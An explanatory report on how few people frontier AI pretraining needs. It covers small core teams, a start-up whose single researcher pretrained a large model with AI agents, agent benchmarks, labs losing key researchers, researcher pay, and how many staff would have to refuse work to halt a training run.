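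But good researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips. Moonshot reports that K3's design and recipe made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which is equivalent to having 2.5 times the chips. Magic's gain was larger. Neither company needed thousands of people to find these improvements. However, once the ideas are public, a large laboratory can adopt them too, and it still has more chips.

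### Which work more people can share

Nathan Lambert concludes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that core modelling teams stay small even as the companies around them grow. This helps to explain why small companies do so well. Lambert worked on language models at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, and also spoke to leaders of frontier laboratories, partly off the record.

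A laboratory can easily add staff to collect data, write evaluations or decide on product features, because they can do most of this work without constant contact with the people designing the model. Lambert thinks it "seems impossible" to spread the final decisions on pretraining architecture and data over more people. A laboratory does only a few big pretraining runs a year, and all the proposed improvements have to fit into them, so somebody has to decide which ones to include.

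Extra people can do harm by fighting over who controls what or pushing for their own contribution to be in the final model. Lambert thinks organisations can do plenty of good research and still fail to combine it. Leaders also cause trouble when they impose a technical choice that experiments don't support.

Readers can't check the private conversations, and Lambert gives no figure for a small core team, but his account fits the public evidence. Borgeaud described a limit on how much complexity Gemini's pretraining team could absorb, and Feinberg said that the people who design recipes also have to look after runs. Lambert likewise advises against separating engineers too sharply from the people who train the models. Google's 150 to 200 pretraining staff don't contradict him, because that number includes infrastructure staff and many people who run experiments without making the final decisions.

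*A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 43 people for a South Korean model. Twenty worked on data, 18 on the model, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Data was also the largest group in GPT-4's pretraining credits. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean company Upstage, credits 52 people, 12 of them from universities. These lists show that a few dozen people can produce a large model, but not that a group this small could produce one of the best.

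DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax each have people who can make the final decisions on a training run well enough to stay fairly close to the frontier, so the necessary judgement is not confined to a few people at the largest American companies. If a handful of people make these decisions at each laboratory, they could still be the hardest to replace, and a laboratory that lost them might need months to hire or train others.

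Lambert's project Tülu 3 illustrates the difference between inventing a method and applying it. Ai2 developed this open recipe for post-training between mid-July and 21 November 2024. It had more than 20 authors, most of them researchers rather than engineers. They evaluated about 1,000 saved models, including some from competitors, and kept between 100 and 600 chips busy throughout. To save computing power, they ran roughly 80% of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters and only a handful on the largest, which had 405 billion.

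Now that the recipe exists, Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply it, which is a tenth to a fifth of the original team if that team had 20 people. He also estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources (chips as well as people) of repeating well-documented work. Paino's claim about GPT-4 implies a similar ratio for people, since five to ten is about a fourteenth to a seventh of the 68 people OpenAI credited for pretraining.

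The similarity may be a coincidence, because Tülu 3 involved no pretraining. Ai2 started from Meta's finished Llama 3.1 base models, and its largest experiments used 256 chips for a few days, whereas Meta had used 16,384 for weeks. A failed run wasted little computing power, so the team could train hundreds of versions and keep the best. Lambert said the project's main bottleneck was computing power, and the second was finding people willing to keep running new data experiments, which he considered some of the most useful and least glamorous work.

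## A large model pretrained by one researcher with AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could run many of the experiments that Lambert had struggled to staff. On 21 October 2026, Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, announced a coding model, Mirendil-Base. Mirendil (2026) says one researcher, working with agents, pretrained it from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. It has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, a range that includes the largest version of Llama 3. Hugging Face guessed that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today by building on earlier work. Mirendil used one person for a model of roughly that size, who also had to produce the recipe and the software.

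### Starting from an empty repository

Mirendil wanted to find out how much one person could do with agents, so it limited the existing code they could use. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the researcher and the agents could not use an existing pretraining framework or start from anyone else's code. They had to write the training software, the architecture, the training algorithm and the data preparation programs themselves. According to 杨's *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (2026), they started with an empty code repository and built only on general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX.

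They also used only public data, such as code from GitHub, web pages and existing datasets. Mirendil bought no data, and it ruled out distillation and synthetic data, which is text that an AI model writes for use in training. So it did not train on answers collected from a rival's chatbot. (Recent public code and web pages contain some AI-written text anyway.)

Although these rules excluded other people's code, the project still drew on their knowledge. The language models behind the agents had learned from much published code and research, probably including the frameworks that Mirendil refused to use. 字母榜 adds that the project used popular open-source projects as examples. The researcher and agents were therefore much like experienced engineers who join a new company and rewrite familiar software from memory.

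Other companies' models must also have written most of the code, because Mirendil-Base was Mirendil's first model and the agents couldn't have run on an earlier one.

The $10 million covers the agents' usage, data processing, small experiments and the final run, whereas DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 and Magic's $4 million both exclude experiments. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $10 million would buy 5 million chip-hours, less than twice what V3's final run used. Five million chip-hours over three and a half months is about 2,000 chips running continuously. The real average was probably lower because some of the money went on agents, though Mirendil may have paid a different price for its chips.

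A run on 2,000 chips, like DeepSeek's for V3, would probably break down about once a day. One person can't be on call day and night for weeks, so software must have dealt with many of the failures. Some of that could have been automatic recovery of the kind Meta and ByteDance use, which needs no AI. But Mirendil says its agents also diagnosed failures, which Meta's engineers did themselves on OPT-175B.

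### What the researcher still decided

The agents wrote more than 99% of the code and ran the experiments. The researcher decided which ideas to try, which results to trust and when to step in.

The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how many researchers a lab needs. 字母榜 notes that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but Anthropic did not shrink to a handful of researchers. Much of the work in pretraining is running and monitoring experiments. Borgeaud, who had 150 to 200 people on Gemini 3's pretraining, expected agents to speed up this work during 2026. By October, Mirendil's agents had taken on most of it, as well as the coding.

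The single researcher at Mirendil also had no colleagues to coordinate with, whereas Google's team has to fit many people's ideas into one recipe. The researcher could make all the final decisions, while agents did work that would otherwise have required a team. Avoiding coordination probably saved a good deal of time, so the researcher and agents may have replaced fewer people than a count of the tasks would suggest.

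A drawback of working alone is that nobody else questions the researcher's judgement. At OpenAI, one engineer found the bug behind GPT-4.5's crashes after most of the team had backed other explanations. A lone researcher can have several agents investigate different explanations at once, but must still decide which of the agents' reports to believe.

The researcher's colleagues also had unusual experience. 字母榜 puts the staff at about 20, recruited from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the company had people who knew how to pretrain a model. Its two founders had also already worked on how to make agents do it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta both worked on mathematical reasoning and coding for Gemini before moving to Anthropic, where Neyshabur co-led a team trying to build an AI scientist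 and Mehta started an effort to automate AI research.

For this reason 字母榜 doubts that Mirendil has lowered the barrier much. An ordinary engineer could not easily direct such a project, and most small teams can't spend $10 million. It is not yet known whether the method works for other people. If it works only for those with years of experience at a leading laboratory, a ruler would need fewer specialists but would still have to find them among the same small group.

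It is also hard to say how easily Mirendil could have replaced its researcher halfway through. Wheeler's objection to the truck factor applies here, since the code's history would show almost nothing about what any person understood. A successor would have inherited a large body of software that no human had written, but could have asked agents to explain it, and the researcher's colleagues knew the field. It would have been harder to recover the reasons for decisions that the researcher had never written down.

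### How well Mirendil-Base predicts code

Mirendil tested its model on seven outside code repositories published after training, so the model could not have memorised them. The test measures loss in bits per byte, as Magic's comparison did. A loss of *b* means that the model gave the correct next byte (roughly, the next character) an average probability of 2⁻ᵇ, using the geometric mean. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the losses in the second column, and the third column is calculated from them.

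| Model | Loss in bits per byte | Average probability of the correct byte | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | 87.5% | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | 85.7% | Base model |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | 84.6% | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | 84.5% | Base model |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | 84.3% | Base model |

(字母榜 lists another model, Inkling, among those in the comparison, but gives no score for it.)

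The probabilities are close together because most characters in a program are easy to guess. For example, the first half of a variable's name is usually enough to predict the rest. The models differ mainly on the few characters that are hard to predict, so a gap of one or two percentage points can matter.

Mirendil-Base's loss was about 9% lower than V4-Pro's and 10% lower than Nemotron's, the only two rivals that are base models. The comparisons with K3 and GLM-5.3 are less fair because post-training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. 字母榜 points out that K3 is therefore further ahead than its score suggests. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3's base model may be closer to Mirendil-Base than the table shows, or even ahead of it.

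Mirendil-Base also had two advantages over V4-Pro. It specialises in code, while DeepSeek built V4-Pro for many subjects. It is about six months newer, so its training data could include more recent code that uses the same style and libraries as the test repositories.

Magic had already beaten V4-Pro's base model on code in September, with a loss about 4% lower on its own private test. The two small companies used different tests, so we can't tell which has the better model. But if both could beat V4-Pro within a few weeks of each other, it was probably no longer very hard for a specialised coding model to beat.

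The comparison leaves out the best closed models, but Mirendil-Base is very unlikely to be ahead of them. It was behind K3 on code, its speciality, and K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's tests. Predicting code is also a different task from writing it. As MoveTheNeedle.news notes, it would take another kind of test to show whether the model can deliver working software fixes.

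### Larger runs and post-training

Two larger models were still in training at the time of the announcement. Mirendil-Base-Large, with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% through its run. Mirendil-Base-XL, with between 2 and 10 trillion, was about 19% through, and 字母榜 reports that its score had already nearly caught up with Large's. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because a larger network usually learns more from each token and uses more computation on it. The first fifth of XL's run may have used more computation than all of Large's training up to that point.

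XL will be a much better test of how few people frontier work needs. Its size range includes K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, and a run of that size normally needs many more chips, so more can go wrong. Improvements that work in small experiments may also fail at that size, as Magic found. The $10 million budget applies only to Mirendil-Base. Mirendil has since raised $1 billion, so a lack of money is less likely to stop it from finishing the larger runs.

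Mirendil turned Mirendil-Base into a model called Fern with only a short round of post-training. Fern can take in 10 million tokens at once, which *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) compares to about half a million lines of code, or several days of an agent's work. Mirendil tested how well Fern uses long inputs with a standard test called RULER and promised fuller results later. On 28 October developers could apply for early access but could not yet use the model.

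Mirendil credits one researcher with the pretraining but says "we" post-trained the model into Fern, so the claim about one researcher doesn't cover post-training. A single person might have managed that too, but it takes different skills, and at OpenAI mostly different people did the two jobs for GPT-4. Tests of agents had also neglected post-training and mostly covered writing fast routines for chips and training base models, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research. Researchers in Germany and at Thoughtful Lab created PostTrainBench to test post-training. It gives agents limited computing power to improve an existing model's performance on a given dataset.

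### Agents working without a researcher

Other tests, in which agents work alone, give some idea of how much Mirendil's researcher contributed. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* presents 153 such runs by 18 AI models. NanoGPT is a small public program for training language models, and people compete to make it reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In this version, the agents try to improve the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the network's parameters. The scores appear to count training steps, so lower is better. Improvements found on small models can also matter for large ones. The optimizer Muon came out of an earlier NanoGPT speedrun, and Moonshot and DeepSeek later used it at full scale.

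Prime Intellect measures how much of the gap between the starting program and the human record each agent closed. Its percentages imply that the starting program took about 3,290 steps and the record about 2,600. The table shows some of the results as of August 2026, with the one-day percentages calculated from the step counts.

| Model behind the agent | Gap closed after one day | Best result | Total time |
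|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 12.3% | 1.1 days, still running |

No agent matched the human record, but Fable 5 came within about 5% of it, at 2,726 steps. It kept finding improvements for more than a week, and its final result was twice as good as its result after one day. The best results are not a fair ranking, because some agents had much more time than others. The software around a model may also matter. K3 closed 52.2% of the gap when it used Prime Intellect's own agent program, but only 45.8% when it used Moonshot's, even though the Moonshot run lasted a day and a half longer. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are not among the 18 and would probably do better.

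The agents had an easier job than Mirendil's researcher in one respect. Each speedrun attempt takes little compute and produces a clear score, so an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever works. Someone preparing a large run has to forecast which improvements will still help at full size, and a speedrun on one small network doesn't test that skill.

ProgramBench comes closer to the other half of the project, building a large piece of software without inheriting its code. Agents receive a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. EconoTimes reports that in May 2026 none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 18.5% of them. The benchmark's website listed 70.5% as almost solved, meaning the new program passed at least 95% of the tests. EconoTimes gives no human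 score for comparison.

Training software that does 95% of what it should could still ruin a run. Hugging Face, for example, had to restart SmolLM3's training run because of a wrong random seed. Agents can write tests and look for such faults themselves, but at Mirendil the researcher decided which results to trust.

A mathematics project gives a rough idea of how often a person has to step in. In September 2026 the alignment research organisation Resolution had agents translate a 1964 result by Heisuke Hironaka, and some later work, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. EconoTimes reports that the agents wrote roughly 600,000 lines in a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. A researcher intervened about 30 times, or about four times a day. At that rate, three and a half months of agents would cost about $2 million, well within Mirendil's budget. But Lean automatically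 rejects invalid proofs, and no program can do the same for bad decisions about training data, so Mirendil's researcher probably had to intervene more often, or at least think harder each time.

### What Mirendil bought from other companies

Pretraining a large model requires fewer people than it used to. Mirendil used one researcher for work that OpenAI divided among dozens of people on GPT-4, though Mirendil's model was further from the frontier. That researcher also had to produce the software and prepare the data, whereas Paino's team of five to ten would already have both.

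Mirendil's suppliers do other parts of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the company has a multi-year agreement to use Google Cloud's AI chips and Nvidia's infrastructure, and that Baseten supports some of its reinforcement learning. The suppliers' staff keep these computers working, much as Microsoft's engineers did for GPT-4. The companies behind the agents needed hundreds or thousands of people to make the models that wrote Mirendil's code.

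Adding all these people to Mirendil's headcount would be as odd as adding Nvidia's staff to DeepSeek's. Most of the people who made the agents had finished their part before Mirendil's project began, and none of them had to know about it or agree to it.

But unlike a chip, which keeps working after the manufacturer has sold it, an agent that runs on a supplier's computers stops when the supplier closes the account. A company like Mirendil could then lose most of its workforce in a day. It could switch to another supplier, or download an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on its own chips without anyone's permission. An open model would probably need much more help from people, at least until better ones came out. In the speedrun, V4 Pro closed 12% of the gap in its first day, while Fable 5 closed 41%.

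A laboratory that makes its own agents doesn't have this weakness. The people who trained its last model have already put much of their skill into it, and the laboratory can keep using it after they leave. Mirendil hopes to reach this position. 字母榜 reports that the company expects its own models to do part of the work on the next one, though Mirendil says it has not yet reached fully autonomous self-improvement. Mirendil is also testing a product called Lor, which lets other researchers direct hundreds of agents for days at a time. Lor works with other developers' models as well as Fern, so its users could change suppliers without learning a new way of working.

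## What happened when key people left

Three AI labs have released new models after losing prominent researchers. xAI lost every co-founder except Elon Musk. Meta lost most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper. Alibaba lost the technical head of Qwen, its family of language models.

| Laboratory | Who left | Next strong model | Time since the last of these departures | How it ranked |
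|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | All 11 of Musk's co-founders, the last in March 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Four and a half months | Level with OpenAI's best, behind two Claude models |
| Meta | 11 of the 14 Llama authors, 2023 to early 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Over a year | Fourth in the world |
| Alibaba | Qwen's technical lead and its head of post-training, March 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Five months | First among Chinese models for text |

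So work continued at all three. It is harder to say how much the departures slowed it, because each laboratory was also changing managers or hiring at about the same time.

### xAI's co-founders

Several of the 11 people who started xAI with Musk in 2023 did work that a training run depends on. Manuel Kroiss led the pretraining team, Tony Wu led the work on reasoning, and Igor Babuschkin was the chief engineer. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, where he had looked after the uptime and stability of GPT-4's run. Jimmy Ba had co-written the paper on Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

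Eight of the 11 xAI co-founders left in the first three months of 2026, according to dates given by AI Directory and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Kroiss was one of the last two to leave. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models also left after Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February. Some resigned, and the company fired or laid off others.

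xAI's models soon improved a great deal, although The Next Web had concluded that no amount of money could rebuild the research culture these people had created. Grok 4.3 had scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Grok 4.5 scored 56 in July, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August. The firm's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) places Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.

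The founders may still have contributed a lot to that result. xAI hasn't said when it pretrained the base model behind Grok 4.6, and Kroiss's team could have done it before he left. In that case, much of the improvement came from post-training. Even if the pretraining happened after he left, the remaining staff had the company's existing software and Colossus, a cluster of more than 200,000 Nvidia chips. Musk said in March that xAI was being "rebuilt from the foundations up", but he may have meant the organisation more than the training code.

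Poor management could explain both the departures and the weak models that preceded Grok 4.6. On 13 March Musk said that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that its coding tools couldn't compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Nine co-founders had left by about then, six of them since January. Their absence can hardly have weakened products that were already on sale. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models, so weak models may have helped drive people out. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering within a year, which suggests that the trouble went well beyond research.

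The recovery was also incomplete. Around 15 August, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the deal as a way to catch up. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, based mostly on private tests, and no Grok model was among the top six. Perhaps xAI would have kept up better if its founders had stayed, but its rivals were also improving quickly.

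### Meta's Llama authors

Meta lost its researchers more gradually. Fourteen people wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Llama. Business Insider found that only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar still worked at Meta by May 2025. The others had left at intervals since January 2023, according to CryptoRank. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reports that five of them were at Mistral, a French competitor that two of them founded. Naman Goyal, who had also worked on OPT-175B and Llama 3, went to Thinking Machines Lab, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*

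Meta made Llama 2 and Llama 3 while these people were leaving, so it evidently did not need some of them. Llama 4 had a worse reception in April 2025. Critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, which the company denied. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Meta still lacked a dedicated reasoning model.

Llama 4's problems and the authors' departures may have had a common cause, rather than one causing the other. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* links the early departures to disputes over computing power and to pressure on researchers to serve Meta's products. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, so the company as a whole was not short of computing power, and people were arguing about who could use it. Disputes like these can drive researchers away and delay the models that the remaining researchers are working on.

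Meta then replaced much of its AI leadership and staff. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Fortune (2026) reports that Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team "from the ground up" and that the changes left staff feeling "whiplashed".

The new team spent nine months overhauling Meta's pretraining software, model design and data, and released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta said the result could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, according to The Decoder. Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index, *Life After Llama* notes, but was weaker as an agent, scoring 1,427 points on a test of professional tasks, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

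Meta's later models did even better. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the Intelligence Index in September, behind two Claude models. Muse Wonder followed in October and was fourth on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in late November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It did less well on the new version of the Intelligence Index, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top six places.

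The most plausible explanation for this recovery is that Meta used its money to hire good people and let them start again. Inherited software can't explain much of it if Meta really did replace its pretraining system, and computing power isn't a sufficient explanation because Meta already had plenty when it made Llama 4. The new hires also benefited from a year of other laboratories' published research, which probably accounts for part of the tenfold saving. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to K3 also took only a year.

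Meta's experience suggests that a rich company can replace most of a generation of researchers in about a year. We can't tell how much of that year was due to the departures, since Meta might have needed a new approach even if all 14 authors had stayed.

### Qwen's change of leadership

Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's technical work since 2022, resigned on 3 March 2026. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same day. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, had already gone to Meta in January, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates two Chinese news reports. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned as well. Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*.

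Qwen is the best of the three cases for judging the effect of a departure, because it was not in obvious trouble beforehand. Outsiders rated its models highly and morale was good, although some Alibaba executives thought Qwen 3.5, released two weeks earlier, was only half finished.

Lin seems to have left mainly for organisational reasons. Alibaba planned to split his team into separate groups for pretraining, post-training and other functions, and to merge these with groups elsewhere in the company. Lin had argued for bringing such work closer together, much as Feinberg did at Google. A source quoted in Yicai's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* instead blamed a contest that Alibaba had set up between Lin and Steven Hoi, another of its scientists.

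The next day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026) that he hoped Qwen 3.5 would not be the team's "swan song". Alibaba went on to release Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 3 August. It immediately became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena and came second in the world for vision, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026).

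Later that month the team previewed a new architecture for its next generation of models, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) reports. Qwen4-Max came out on 16 November. Alibaba said the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, but a week later it was only 18th on Arena's ranking of agents.

The team probably recovered quickly because most of its members seem to have stayed. Alibaba chose one of them, Dayiheng Liu, to lead Qwen's language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu had run reinforcement learning and had challenged Alibaba's executives about their plans at an emergency meeting after Lin resigned. The team also had some experience of losing a leader, since Zhou Chang, an earlier technical head, had left for ByteDance in 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026).

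A new hire and more computing power may also have helped. Alibaba had hired Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini 3 at Google DeepMind, and he was expected to take over post-training. Qwen's staff had long complained of too few chips, and at the emergency meeting the executives said that Qwen's models were now the company's top priority. If they kept their word, extra computing power could have hidden some of the damage. Lin's team may also have planned much of Qwen3.8-Max before he left. The new architecture is better evidence that his colleagues could carry on without him, though he may have influenced that too.

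### What very high pay shows

The high pay some researchers receive may seem at odds with the idea that nobody is irreplaceable. The Next Web reports that Meta offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep its top researchers. That averages $75 million a year for one person, more than MiniMax paid its entire staff in the first half of 2026. The $300 million is a reported maximum, so most offers were presumably lower.

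Two other large figures are less useful as evidence of pay. An executive at ByteDance told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that Lin was "at least a USD 100 million talent", but that was an opinion, not an offer. Meta spent $14.3 billion on nearly half of Scale AI, so that figure can't be treated as the price of hiring Wang.

Even $75 million a year is small compared with the cost of computing. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, running 200,000 chips costs $9.6 million a day. A researcher who prevented eight wasted days a year on a cluster the size of Colossus would therefore be worth the salary. The researcher could save that much by making one good decision about which experiments to skip, or by preventing one failed run. The laboratory could still train the model without this person, but training would take slightly longer or cost more.

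Releasing a model early is also valuable. If having a better model than its competitors earns a laboratory an extra $100 million a month, it could afford to pay $300 million to someone who brought the release forward by three months, even if its other researchers would have produced the same model without them. Rivals' bids push the price up further, because the losers may have to compete against the person. A recruit from another laboratory may also know which ideas failed there, so the new employer can avoid trying them.

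A company might pay far more for someone it could not replace. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion when it bought the company, and $300 million is about 0.1% of that. An owner who believed one resignation would leave the company unable to train models would have reason to offer several billion dollars to prevent it. The argument has limits because researchers don't always demand the most they could get, some would leave whatever the offer, and employers may misjudge who matters.

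Someone at a rival company thought Lin was worth at least $100 million, yet his former team still released a leading Chinese model five months after he resigned. High pay is good evidence that employers think some researchers greatly speed up their work, but it is poor evidence that a training run would fail without them.

### Why losing a team could be different

A lab can usually survive losing people one at a time because it has time to adjust after each departure. Suppose two people can do a job and training another takes six months. If one of them leaves each year, the lab can train a replacement each time and always has someone who can do the job. If both leave in the same week, nobody can do it for six months.

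The Llama authors left one at a time, on average every two or three months, and DeepSeek's departures were also spread over time. Several people left Alibaba together, but they were a small part of a team of 100, and the colleagues who stayed knew the models, the software and the unfinished plans. If all 100 had left, Alibaba could not have promoted Liu, and Zhou Hao and other newcomers would have had to work out for themselves why the team had made its choices.

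xAI comes closest to losing a whole team, with eight co-founders and more than 50 other people gone within months. But management chose to dismiss some of them, presumably because it thought it could do without them. Others had time to hand over their work, and enough people remained to release two much better models that summer. A laboratory could not choose who left in a sudden walkout, and it might lose exactly the people who would normally train replacements.

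All three laboratories also had rich owners and could recruit from their competitors. Meta hired Hui from Qwen, along with some of the people who left xAI. Researchers who change employers reduce one laboratory's supply of skill but add to another's. If specialists at many laboratories simultaneously refused to work, employers would have far fewer replacements to hire, however much money they offered.

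The one published guess about how long recovery from a larger loss would take came from an investor, who told 36Kr in March that if "this group" really left, Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year while Alibaba rebuilt and retrained the team. That estimate looks too pessimistic if the investor meant only Lin and the few who resigned with him, and it is untested if the investor meant most of the core team.

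## Who could stop a run by refusing to work

The number of people who would have to refuse to work before a run stopped depends on how many people can do each job and how few are enough to do it. That number is easier to work out than how long a laboratory would take to recover from a mass refusal, which nobody knows.

### Why a small team is hard to block

Suppose N people can do a job and k of them are enough. The job stops only if fewer than k are willing to work, so a blocking group needs at least N − k + 1 people. If five of the 24 people on GPT-4's rota were enough, it would need 24 − 5 + 1 = 20.

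| Qualified people (N) | Enough to do the job (k) | Must refuse (N − k + 1) | Share of the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 15 | 63% |
| 24 | 5 | 20 | 83% |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The fewer people a run needs, the harder it is to stop, unless hardly anyone else is qualified. If the run for Gemini 2.0 Flash needed all five people Feinberg remembered being on the rota, and nobody else at Google could have learned the work in time, any one of them could have stopped it. If three were enough and a dozen colleagues could have stepped in, 15 of the 17 would have had to refuse.

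A simple majority is nowhere near enough for GPT-4's rota. If each of the 24 decided by tossing a coin, the chance of 20 or more refusing would be about one in 1,300. Even if each person were 80% likely to refuse, the run would survive slightly more often than not. (Real colleagues talk to each other, so their decisions would not be independent. That makes a nearly unanimous refusal more likely than these figures suggest, and a nearly unanimous decision to carry on more likely too.)

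### The scarcest skill

A run needs several kinds of work, and it stops if any one of them stops. If N people can do a job and at least k are needed, the job stops when N − k + 1 of them refuse. The size of the blocking group is therefore the smallest value of N − k + 1 among the jobs. In the table below, N comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 credits, which list who did what, and the values of k are invented for illustration.

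| Job | People credited (N) | Assumed to be enough (k) | Must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware correctness | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Compute cluster | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Distributed training software | 14 | 3 | 12 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 | 2 | 14 |
| Watching the run | 24 | 5 | 20 |

On these assumptions, the right seven people, about a tenth of the 68 credited for pretraining, could have stopped the run by refusing to work. But 19 people on the rota could have refused without stopping it if two of the remaining five could check hardware and those five could cover everything else.

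The table leaves out the 36 people credited for data because most of their work comes before the run. They could delay the next model more easily than one already in training.

Taking the smallest value works only if one person can cover several jobs at once. Suppose the same four engineers are the only people who can do two jobs, and each job needs two of them full time. Stopping either job alone would take three refusals, but the two jobs together need all four engineers, so one refusal is enough. The formula therefore has to be applied to combinations of jobs as well, counting each person once and adding up the values of k. For GPT-4, hardware, training software and watching the run together have 24 different people and need ten, which gives 15. Every other combination in the table also gives more than seven, so the hardware group's seven is still the smallest value.

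A credit list can make a skill look scarcer than it is. Phil Tillet probably could not have blocked the GPT-4 run alone, although he is the only person credited under "Long context kernels", the fast chip routines that helped the model handle long texts. Scott Gray could probably have taken over if Tillet had refused. Gray's only GPT-4 credits are for running the finished model, but OpenAI's reference list includes a 2017 work on similar routines by Gray, Alec Radford and a colleague. The routines were presumably also finished before the main run began.

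### Replacements who arrive late

If M more people can become qualified in the time the laboratory can wait, the blocking group grows to N + M − k + 1.

GPT-4's credits suggest who the first replacements might have been. They include a separate hardware list for the vision part of the project, and three of its four members, Oleg Boiko, Trevor Cai and Alethea Power, are not among the eight on the pretraining list. If those three could have taken over after a week, seven of the original eight could have halted the run for that week, but a longer halt would have required ten of the 11 to refuse. The vision list for the compute cluster adds one new name, Rory Carmichael, so a longer halt there would also have required ten of 11 people to refuse.

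If the laboratory could wait two months, perhaps the rest of the rota could learn to check hardware. Then 26 people could do it, and blocking it would take 25 refusals. The cluster job would be easier to block, at ten refusals, until the laboratory trained more people for that too. A manager who fears a walkout should therefore train people first for the job that the fewest refusals would block, and then for whichever job takes its place.

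Waiting is expensive, but a laboratory can afford it. A week's halt on a cluster the size of Llama 3's would waste about $7 million at the price Meta paid for idle chips during OPT-175B's training. The loss could be smaller if the laboratory used the chips for experiments in the meantime, or larger if a rival released a better model first.

### Workers outside the credits

The credits omit or barely mention many people whose work a run depends on. Direct accounts of what would happen if they refused to work are hard to find, so the judgements here rest mostly on how training works.

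| Group | A run under way | The next run |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Slower at first, and possibly stopped later | Delayed if it needs new machines |
| Cloud provider's engineers | Could stop it | Could stop it until the laboratory moved |
| Paid annotators | No effect on pretraining | Post-training delayed or worse |
| Maintainers of shared software | No effect | More work for the laboratory's own staff |
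| Security guards | No effect | Little effect |

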